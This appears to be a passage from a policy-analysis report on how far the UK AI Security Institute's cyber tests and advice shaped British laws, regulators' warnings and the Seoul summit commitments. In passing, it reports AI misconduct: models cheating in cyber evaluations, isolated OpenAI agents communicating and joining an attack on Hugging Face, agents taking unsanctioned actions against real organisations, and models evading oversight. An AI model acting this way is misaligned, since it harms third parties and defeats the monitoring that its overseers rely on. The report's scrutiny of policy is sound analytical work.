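The government's factsheet mentioned policy decisions as well as public understanding, so counting policy citations is fair to the institute. On 26 January, Lloyd made a more specific promise, telling the Lords that the institute's findings would inform the regulators who oversee AI. As examples of regulators already acting, she mentioned the data protection regulator's guidance on AI and the medicines regulator's trial scheme for AI medical devices, but she did not link either to the institute. Regulators publish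 reasons, and often references, with their guidance, so her promise is easier to check than the one in the factsheet.

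## The UK institute's cyber tests and British cyber policy

Lloyd promised the Lords that the institute's findings would inform regulators. Less than three months later, on 21 April 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services in writing to assess the security risks from advanced AI, citing the institute's test of a new Anthropic model as a reason. Ministers had cited the same test to business leaders six days earlier. The link between the cyber tests and these warnings is well documented, but there is much less evidence connecting the tests with the AI clause that the government added to a cyber security bill in October.

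The AI Security Institute's own claim is modest. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May, the institute said it tracks progress "to help inform how governments prepare for frontier AI" and then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends Britain online and publishes advice to businesses. The minister who told peers in June about the institute's early access to Anthropic's models went a little further, saying this access had served "to identify risks in advance", according to Westminster Brief, but did not name any of those risks in that answer.

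### The tests

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

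The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model has to chain many steps together. The institute built one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. Staff estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

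These ranges were easier than real targets. Nobody was defending the networks, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it network access. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but they could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

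In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, a rise from three completions to six could be luck, although no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

Ministers made most use of the institute's estimate of how fast AI models' cyber abilities are improving. For each model, staff estimate the length of the longest tasks it can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. They then fit an exponential curve to the best models' results over time and calculate how long this figure takes to double. In November 2025 they estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 they revised it to 4.7 months for the period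 since late 2024. Achievable tasks become about 2.8 times longer in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9 times longer at the revised rate.

The AI Security Institute cautioned that only six of the tasks behind the estimate would take an expert eight hours or more, and that its staff had estimated the human time for many tasks instead of measuring it. It also limited how much text a model could process per task, which made results comparable but understated what the models could do. But the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, and the institute did not know whether a faster trend had begun.

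In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to treat individual scores with caution. That month it also found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the newer figure holds, defenders have less time before an ability first seen in a closed model becomes available to everyone.

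The table sets the tests beside the main government actions and incidents.

| Date | Event | Link to the institute's work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Government publishes the AI cyber security code | Too early for the 2026 tests; earlier work unsettled | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Government introduces the cyber bill | Too early for the 2026 tests | None |
| April 2026 | NCSC guidance on preparing for frontier AI | The institute describes joint work | Recorded contribution |
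| 15 April 2026 | Ministers' letter to business leaders | Cites the Mythos test and the doubling time | Attributed uptake |
| 21 April 2026 | Ofcom's letter to essential services | Cites the Mythos test | Attributed uptake |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Outside event | None |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan's speech on AI security | Gives the institute work on AI incidents | Named role |
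| 19 October 2026 | Government tables its AI clause | No reported citation | Match only |
| Late November 2026 | Bank of England warns about frontier AI | No reported citation | Match only |

### The April warnings

*AI cyber threats* (2026) is a clear case of attributed uptake. In it, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis told business leaders on 15 April that the threat they faced was changing. They wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They also called the institute's finding on pace significant and used it to argue that businesses should plan for rapid progress over the next year.

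Kendall and Jarvis did not report the finding accurately, however. They wrote that the institute assessed "frontier model capabilities" to be doubling every four months, but the institute had measured the length of cyber tasks. Doubling every four months implies eightfold growth in a year, compared with just under sixfold at the institute's figure of 4.7 months. Officials may have had a newer estimate that included the Mythos results, but the institute's May post does not give one.

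Ministers probably got the figure from inside government, which fits the institute's account of how it shares results. They wrote about a faster doubling time in a letter in April, but the institute described its February revision as an internal estimate and explained it publicly only in May. The government updated the letter's web page on 22 April, also before the May post.

The test made the advice more urgent but changed little of its content. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the steps to take were the same as those the government recommended for traditional cyber threats. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, and urged companies to get certified under the existing Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up to the NCSC's free early warning service.

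Besides the institute's tests, the ministers cited Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and OpenAI's expansion of its programme giving trusted users access to cyber tools. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, published a separate warning in the Financial Times at the same time. Ministers would probably have written to businesses that month even if the institute had tested nothing. But they would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, with no British figure for the pace of change.

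Ofcom's letter is in some ways better evidence, because the regulator works at arm's length from the ministry that then housed the institute. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) linked directly to the institute's post. In it, Natalie Black, who runs Ofcom's infrastructure work, told operators that she expected them to assess the risks from frontier AI and take "appropriate mitigating action", and that Ofcom would check on their progress. She relied on security duties the operators already had, so the test did not create an obligation, but it gave Ofcom grounds to ask companies what they were doing about an existing one.

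Black described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, while the ministers had written "substantially". The institute's post gives some support for each word, since its staff saw "continued improvement" in the capture-the-flag exercises and "significant improvement" in the simulated attacks. Black also cited the ministers' letter, which may be part of why she wrote.

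She also pointed operators to a recent NCSC note on frontier AI. This is probably the post on preparing for frontier AI that the AI Security Institute says it had recently released jointly with the NCSC. If so, Ofcom passed on the institute's work twice, once without naming the institute. The guidance counts as a recorded contribution, although the record of joint authorship comes from the institute itself and does not show who wrote which part.

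Other official statements that year were less closely connected to the tests. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, asked AI companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour" to build a "national cyber shield", defensive AI that could find and repair software flaws at machine speed. Computer Weekly presented his speech as following a decision by Anthropic. Developers' own disclosures clearly had some influence on ministers' timing.

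The Bank of England flagged risks from frontier AI models in late November, according to Reuters in The Straits Times, which does not say what evidence the Bank relied on. A May note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) on the official response to AI cyber threats mentions the Bank, so it had been paying attention for some time. By November it had more recent reasons for concern than the institute's April test. ITPro reported that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Without a citation from the Bank, its warning is consistent with the institute's test but cannot be shown to have resulted from it.

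### The AI cyber security code

The NCSC was advising on AI security well before Mythos. In January 2025 the government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI, after a call for views in 2024. The NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a slide presentation, sets out the code under the NCSC's name and describes the NCSC as the "UK's National Technical Authority on cyber security". It also makes clear that the NCSC gives advice and is neither a policy department nor a regulator.

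The institute could have contributed to the code. It had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023 and published its first results, on cyber and other subjects, in May 2024. But the NCSC was the more natural adviser, because the code is about protecting AI systems from attack, while the institute's cyber tests measure what AI systems can do to others.

The presentation is evidence that the NCSC helped promote the code, but it does not establish who shaped the text. A credit to the NCSC, the institute or anyone else would be strongest if it appeared in the government's response to the call for views. Nothing in the presentation supports a grade for the institute here, and the 2026 tests came more than a year too late to have had any effect.

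### Narayan's October speech

On 12 October Narayan announced a set of security measures at Imperial College London. He called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, reported that he also wanted more done about AI agents acting without authorisation. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running software or using websites.)

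The announcements' clearest role for the institute was a new task. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute would work with the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) to "develop robust ways" of responding to and containing incidents involving AI agents.

Narayan gave a different origin for the plan to use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government systems. He said it built on the government's vulnerability-monitoring service, which had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had also used frontier models in internal hackathons and found more than 400 flaws, which staff then patched. The institute's tests had suggested that such models would be good at this work, but the coordination centre had tried them on real public systems. The plan matches the institute's findings, but the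 evidence does not show that those findings led to it.

Narayan also confirmed in the speech that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its access had been in doubt since reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access. Reuters, in The Indian Express, was more careful, noting that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. However, the institute had written in September that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

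Narayan acknowledged the weakness, telling reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The April warnings rested on a test that required access to a model and that the institute completed within about a week of the model's announcement.

Narayan said a National Cyber Action Plan would also appear "soon". In April, Kendall and Jarvis had promised it "shortly", and on 1 December ITPro reported that it was due the following week. Because the plan would cover spending and organisation, it would be a stricter test of whether the institute's findings shaped policy than a letter of warning.

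### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The bill updates 2018 rules on the security of essential services such as energy and health. *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks*, the government's announcement of the bill, quotes the NCSC's Horne in support. Because the bill was introduced five months before the Mythos tests, the tests could only have influenced the AI provisions that ministers added later.

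MPs and peers had asked for such provisions first. In May, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, supported the plan, but that the government had not endorsed it. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that by 23 July Baroness Kidron had tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered chatbots.

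*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) described peers' own call for a shutdown power. Narayan announced amendments covering "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered threats in his October speech, and the government tabled its AI clause on 19 October.

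Between May and September, AI agents attacked real organisations. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* gives these figures and reports that the incident was one of the reasons for three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the institute. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called the incident the most severe activity of its kind from its models. The article also describes agents targeting an Australian government website containing health information.

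These incidents explain the clause better than the April tests do. The government had the Mythos results throughout May and still did not back Sobel's amendment, although his proposal was far more drastic than the clause the government eventually tabled. The clause's stated aim also supports this explanation. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, wrote that the Hugging Face attack "is widely seen as why the Lords added AI agents to the Bill". Miller does not say who sees it this way and works for a company that monitors AI agents, so this is weaker evidence than the timing.

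The phrase "loss of control" also has older sources. According to the House of Lords Library, MI5 included the possibility in its annual threat update on 16 October 2025, two months before the institute published its Trends Report and about a year before ministers tabled the clause.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model. Miller thought the clause was too weak. He described it as a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident, and said companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. In a speech,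 Narayan had promised work on identifying and reporting near misses as well as serious incidents.

Smith also complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for proper scrutiny. Industry consultation is to come afterwards, alongside secondary legislation. An earlier consultation would have recorded whose evidence the government found persuasive, so its absence makes influence on the clause harder to trace. The clause's scope was also unclear to MPs. According to Miller, when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah pressed the minister in the Commons for a case that the clause would cover, the minister had none ready and suggested he might reply by letter.

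The institute could have given him an example from its own work. In a report published between late July and late September, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A follow-up on 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. The institute also reported on 28 September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

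The institute's work and the summer's incidents therefore partly overlap as explanations for the clause. Ministers drafting a power to investigate agents that escape control had a case inside their own government, and new test results on the same behaviour two weeks before Narayan's speech. Either could have influenced them. But no minister is reported to have given either as a reason, and the attack on Hugging Face was larger and much better known, so the link between the institute's work and the clause remains "match only".

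## Two British laws, one on abuse imagery and one promised for frontier AI

Neither the institute nor ministers appear to have credited it with the AI clause in the cyber bill. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a post of 17 December 2025, AISI did claim to have "helped to shape" an earlier law. This was a measure to let approved bodies test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse imagery, and Parliament passed it in April 2026. The government has yet to introduce its promised law on frontier AI, or to give the institute the statutory footing that its leaders called critical.

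### The testing law

Making or possessing child sexual abuse imagery is a crime in Britain, even to test whether an AI model will produce it. Most developers have therefore relied on indirect tests, which the institute calls imperfect. On 12 November 2025 the government tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise organisations to test models directly and give those organisations a defence against prosecution. The UK government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as examples of possible testers. The IWF is a charity that finds abuse imagery online and helps remove it.

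The bill already contained a narrower version of the power that ministers presented as new. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (UK government, 2025) describes how clause 63 let ministers authorise tests for investigating "child sexual abuse image-generators", meaning tools that someone has made or adapted for that purpose. The amendment replaced this with a power to authorise tests of any technology that might produce illegal material, including ordinary commercial models. It also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister who presented the amendments to the Lords, added in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that testers could look for other kinds of abuse, such as advice on grooming.

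The institute's claim is modest and vague. "Helped to shape" would be true even if its staff had only made useful comments on a single draft. The institute did not say which provision its staff worked on, when, or what they proposed.

The institute was more specific about two other pieces of work, saying that it would help the Home Office consult experts on the conditions for testing and that it had written a safety protocol with Thorn, a child protection organisation. Thorn (2025) confirms that it co-wrote the protocol, which advises developers and model-hosting companies on preventing misuse at each stage from training onwards. But the protocol is voluntary guidance, and the two organisations published it five weeks after the government tabled the amendment.

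### Checking the claim

Hanson introduced the amendments in the Lords on 27 November. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), he argued that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for these risks. He did not mention the institute in that speech. Its name is also absent from the other official papers on the amendment and from the statement the IWF (2025) issued on the day of the announcement.

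| Record | Date | Mention of the institute | Others it names as involved or supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release | 12 November 2025 | None | The IWF |
| Hanson's letter | 12 November 2025 | None | None |
| UK government memorandum | 12 November 2025 | None | None |
| IWF statement | 12 November 2025 | None | Ministers |
| Hanson's opening speech, in Parallel Parliament | 27 November 2025 | None | The Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice |
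| AISI post | 17 December 2025 | "Helped to shape" the law | The Home Office and Thorn, on related work |

The institute's absence from the letter and the memorandum means little, because the Home Office wrote both to explain legal powers to Parliament and named no advisers in either. The press release is better evidence, because it came from DSIT, which then housed the institute and could easily have mentioned it. DSIT quoted the IWF's chief executive and used the charity's count of reports of AI-generated abuse material, which rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. But the institute's staff were DSIT officials, and departments seldom thank their own officials for policy advice.

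The institute also had a working relationship with the Home Office well before the amendment. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister wrote that he had launched a criminal misuse team there, which would "partner directly with the Home Office" on research. A statement published by the UK Parliament listed child sexual abuse among the crimes that concerned the institute. In May 2025, nearly six months before the amendment, someone asked the government about almost the same subject, namely whether it planned to require pre-release safety assessments to ensure that AI models could not generate abuse material. The minister's answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, cited the institute's partnership with the Home Office. It also described changes to the law in the Crime and Policing Bill, but linked the institute only to research.

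The amendment also fits the institute's expertise, because it extended the testing power from purpose-built tools to general-purpose models, which the institute's staff test. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could authorise someone in another government department to run tests, so the institute could become a tester. But AI developers and the IWF had just as much use for the wider power, and any of them could have asked for it.

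The IWF's involvement is easier to document. Its *Briefing from the Internet Watch Foundation* (2024) says the charity asked the Prime Minister in July 2023 to make AI-generated abuse imagery a priority for the Bletchley summit. The institute did not open until that November. The IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025) describes a long campaign to ban AI tools built to generate abuse imagery and manuals for making it with AI. The Home Secretary announced both bans in February 2025, and the charity's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, then gave evidence to the MPs examining the bill. However, this campaign was about the new criminal offences. The IWF welcomed the testing defence, which it called the government's proposal, and said it had met Narayan that week, but it did not claim the idea as its own.

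The institute's claim is believable, but it counts as "no public trace" because the institute's own post cannot corroborate it, and joint research on a type of crime is not evidence that the institute helped draft a law about it. One sentence from a Home Office minister about what the institute contributed would raise the grade to "recorded contribution".

### The law's present status

The bill became law on 29 April 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that only certain provisions came into force two months later. These did not include the new offence of making or possessing an image generator, which the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked as not in force in late August.

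A UK Home Office factsheet from May, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the Act's testing defence as a power for the Secretary of State to let relevant organisations hold image generators for purposes such as testing. Before anyone can test a model under the Act, ministers must make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve, and then choose the testers. It is unclear whether they have done either.

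The institute may have more influence over this stage than it had over the Act. The Home Office expected the conditions for testing to be technical, and the institute said it would help design safeguards that stop illegal images leaking, set limits on the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing. The government had announced an expert group with much the same job but did not name its members. The regulations will probably come with published papers that show who advised on them. But ministers can set the detailed conditions for each tester without a vote in Parliament, so there may be no public record of advice on those conditions.

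### The promised frontier AI law

The Act lets ministers permit developers to test for abuse imagery, but it doesn't oblige developers to test. In February 2026 an MP asked the government for its assessment of making such testing compulsory. Narayan cited existing law and the Crime and Policing Bill in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. In March 2025 the IWF had said it would keep pressing for another law, the "forthcoming AI Bill", to require developers to build in protections against abuse imagery from the start.

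The institute had good reason to expect a law on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers, but it listed no AI bill for the session. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung reported the government's "plans to move the organisation onto a statutory footing". They called this "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence required" to make AI safer over the long term, and said the change would make clear to developers how they should work with the institute.

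Ilott and Leung did not claim to have persuaded ministers to make these plans, so there is no influence claim to grade, but they clearly recorded what the institute's leaders wanted. A statutory footing could mean an Act that establishes the institute as a body with its own legal duties, so that ministers would find it harder to abolish or redirect. It could also mean giving the institute power to demand models from companies. Ilott and Leung mentioned both power and independence, but did not say what the power would be.

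Ministers' later statements became less definite. In a July 2025 answer republished by Parallel Parliament, Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. The word "most" left room for a separate law on frontier models, but her answer was about AI-generated abuse material and she did not commit to one. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd declined to speculate about new legislation, and by the autumn Narayan was promising to legislate only where necessary.

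The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This went much further than the manifesto, which had concerned only a handful of companies. The government replied in November, again emphasising existing regulators. Burnham then told MPs that common international principles should come first.

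At the start of December 2026 there was still no government bill on frontier AI. Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill in September, which the campaign group Control AI had drafted. According to Mondaq (2026), it would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the resources needed to build it. The bill defines superintelligence by a system's capacity to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. Sobel's bill is much more drastic than the law Labour promised, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

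Some peers tried to use the cyber security bill instead, through Lord Tarassenko's amendments on the institute's powers and the proposed shutdown power. The government rejected the shutdown power. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere. The AI clause that ministers added to the bill in October is the closest they have come to binding rules for frontier developers.

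### The September dispute over access

The institute's reliance on voluntary agreements became a practical problem in September. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to hold back new models from British testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute the power to make companies share their models. Without legislation, the institute could ask developers to honour their agreements, and ministers could appeal to Washington.

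The public evidence does not show how much access the institute lost. Its September letter about Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the firmest evidence, but nobody outside the United States had that model, so Anthropic may have been limiting it to American organisations rather than applying a special rule to Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. This appears to be the time between Politico's report and a Telegraph report on 11 October, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

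Access resumed after talks between the two governments. Asked about access on 12 October, Narayan spoke of a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust. He said he was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", according to The Indian Express. He did not list all the models the institute was testing or announce any guarantee for future ones.

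A British law would have helped only partly. Putting the institute on a statutory footing without giving it powers over companies would have made no difference, because its legal status was not in dispute. A law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would have given ministers bargaining power. But an American company facing a White House request could have complied with both governments by delaying its British release. British businesses would then have waited longer for the model, and the institute would still not have had it. Parliament would also struggle to enforce a demand for a model that its developer had not yet offered to anyone in Britain.

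The law would have been more useful in a dispute with a company acting on its own. A developer that wanted to sell in Britain but found testing inconvenient would have had to cooperate, whereas now it can refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who broadly admire the institute, did not assume Parliament would grant this power. They suggested the institute do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as setting requirements for British companies that check AI systems and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents.

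### Why no law has appeared

One explanation is that the institute had little influence. Its leaders said in November 2024 that a statutory footing was critical, and two years later it did not have one. In that time it had tested dozens of models and reported rapid progress in dangerous capabilities, but no bill followed. If its evidence carried as much weight with ministers as claimed, one might expect at least a draft bill.

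But the government otherwise took the institute seriously. Its funding grew, ministers repeated its findings to businesses and to Parliament, and Burnham adopted its warning about control. No public record shows that the institute asked for a frontier AI bill. Ilott and Leung welcomed a plan that ministers had already announced, and the government said that the institute's main public report did not make policy recommendations. If the institute never asked for a bill, ministers did not reject its advice. It may have pressed for one in private, but then the public record cannot show how well it argued.

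The other explanation is that ministers took the institute's evidence seriously but gave more weight to economic growth and relations with Washington. The part about growth has some support, since Clark based her case for regulating at the point of use on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting economic benefits from AI. The testing law also fits. It went from amendment to Royal Assent in less than six months, so ministers could find parliamentary time for an AI measure when they wanted to. It removed a legal risk for AI companies, whereas a frontier AI law would impose duties on them. However, the testing law was a small addition to a bill already before Parliament, and few people were likely to oppose it.

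The evidence that American objections caused the delay is weaker. In September Burnham said he would assure Trump that Britain's approach was measured, and the access dispute showed how much the institute stood to lose from a quarrel with Washington. A minister could reasonably fear that Britain would lose its voluntary access if it imposed binding rules on American companies. But the dispute came more than two years after the manifesto, so it cannot explain the earlier delay. Ministers did not publicly cite American objections as their reason for waiting, though they would have had diplomatic reasons not to.

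Ministers' stated reasons suggest that the institute's success may also have made the law seem less urgent. In January Lloyd defended voluntary testing by saying it had let the institute test more than 30 models. In May, when an MP asked whether the government would change the cyber bill because of advances in frontier AI, the minister first praised the institute for engaging with the leading companies, according to Westminster Brief. If the argument that voluntary testing was working persuaded colleagues, the institute did affect the decision, but it weakened the case for the legal powers its leaders wanted. The September dispute undermined that argument by showing that good relations with developers did not guarantee access.

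The second of the two main explanations fits the record better, at least for growth. But it lacks important evidence, because no published document shows ministers comparing the institute's findings on frontier risk with the likely cost of a bill. They may have made that comparison carefully, or they may have delayed the bill several times for ordinary reasons, such as a crowded timetable or changes of minister.

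An adviser's influence is generally hard to trace when a government decides not to act. A statute has a text, a date and usually some published reasons, which let an outsider ask what its drafters had read, but a bill that never appears leaves no such record. The lack of a bill shows only that the institute's work was not enough to produce a law by December 2026. Its advice might still have kept the idea under discussion, persuaded ministers to wait or contributed to a narrower measure such as the October clause.

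When ministers openly decline to legislate, as they did in their reply to the Joint Committee, their reasons can be checked like those for any other decision. As reported, the reply was about existing regulators and did not cite the institute's evidence for or against legislating. This report does not grade the wider failure to produce a frontier AI bill, because the institute has not claimed to have caused it and the government has never announced that it abandoned the promise.

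## The 2024 Seoul summit commitments and risk thresholds

Britain has relied on developers' voluntary promises instead of a frontier AI law. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed a statement on severe AI risks. When Ilott and Leung looked back on the institute's first year, they wrote that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies" and that 28 international partners had agreed that frontier models should not exhibit some capabilities "without appropriate mitigations". They added that the institute was working with others "to flesh out specific thresholds".

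A threshold in this sense is the point at which a risk becomes intolerable unless someone reduces it. A company might set one where a model can help a person with little training make a biological weapon.

Securing a promise, having it kept and changing public policy are separate achievements. Ilott and Leung claimed only the first.

### Who secured the companies' promises

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, explaining how they would manage severe risks. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to assess its models, set risk thresholds and explain how it would stay within them. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

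The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said that "the UK and Republic of Korea have secured commitment" from the companies, using the same verb as Ilott and Leung but crediting two governments. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described a larger role for the companies, saying that they had established the commitments in collaboration with both governments.

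The release also quoted 22 company executives and outside experts. Several, including the heads of Cohere and METR, thanked or praised Britain and South Korea, but none of the 22 mentioned the institute. Lee mentioned an "AI Safety Institute", but only as a body he hoped companies would build ties with. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly credits "Korean and UK organizers" with securing the leaders' statement on cooperation between institutes.

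The AI Security Institute's staff attended the summit, but that is weak evidence that they negotiated the commitments. The governments announced the companies' agreement on the opening day, so the negotiators had presumably finished most of the text beforehand. The institute did not mention the commitments in the progress report it published that week, perhaps because ministers had not yet announced them.

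Ilott and Leung's claim about the companies is accurate if "we" means the British government, though the sentence leaves out South Korea. If "we" means the institute, nothing in the public record supports the claim. They evidently used "we" for things that ministers had done. Elsewhere in the same post they wrote that "we signed an agreement with the US AISI" in April 2024, but the institute's own progress report says Donelan and Raimondo made that agreement.

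The institute's staff were DSIT officials, so they could easily have advised the negotiators or drafted the paragraph on thresholds. Successive drafts of the text, or an account from someone who negotiated for one of the companies, would show whether they did.

The commitments did not give the institute a specific role. The companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the 16 had its headquarters in Britain, although Google owns the London-based DeepMind. The institute could take part as a trusted actor only if a company chose to ask it. The UK government's description on the same day gave the institutes a larger role, saying that developers would take input from "governments and AI Safety Institutes".

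### What the ministers agreed

Ilott and Leung gave the right number of partners and correctly named the two kinds of capability that worried them, but the ministers' own wording was weaker. In their statement, published in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers recognised that "severe risks could be posed" by models that could help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and by models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

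The ministers recognised that some capabilities could be dangerous, but they did not agree that models should not have them without safeguards. They came closest to a rule when they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable AI agents. The companies made the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Ilott and Leung therefore described the governments' position as firmer than it was. They did not say that the institute had brought about the ministers' agreement, so there is no claim of influence to grade.

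Ministers also left the thresholds for later, planning to identify them with companies, researchers and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan made the plan sound more definite, saying companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release a model and countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". Lee, quoted in the same release, did not mention thresholds. He emphasised the goals of safety, innovation and inclusion, and offered to share South Korea's work on low-power AI chips. China joined the discussions but did not sign the statement.

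### Whether the institute's tests shaped the texts

A month before the summit, the institute had tested publicly available models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The ministers' statement addressed similar concerns in three of these areas. It mentioned chemical and biological weapons and autonomous replication, and its criteria for judging a model's risk included robustness against attack, which is roughly what the institute's safeguard tests measured.

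The ministers' examples of dangerous capabilities don't include cyber. The institute was already testing models for cyber capabilities, and British ministers and regulators later used its cyber results more directly than its other results. If the negotiators had worked from the institute's list of tests, they would probably have included cyber, unless some governments objected.

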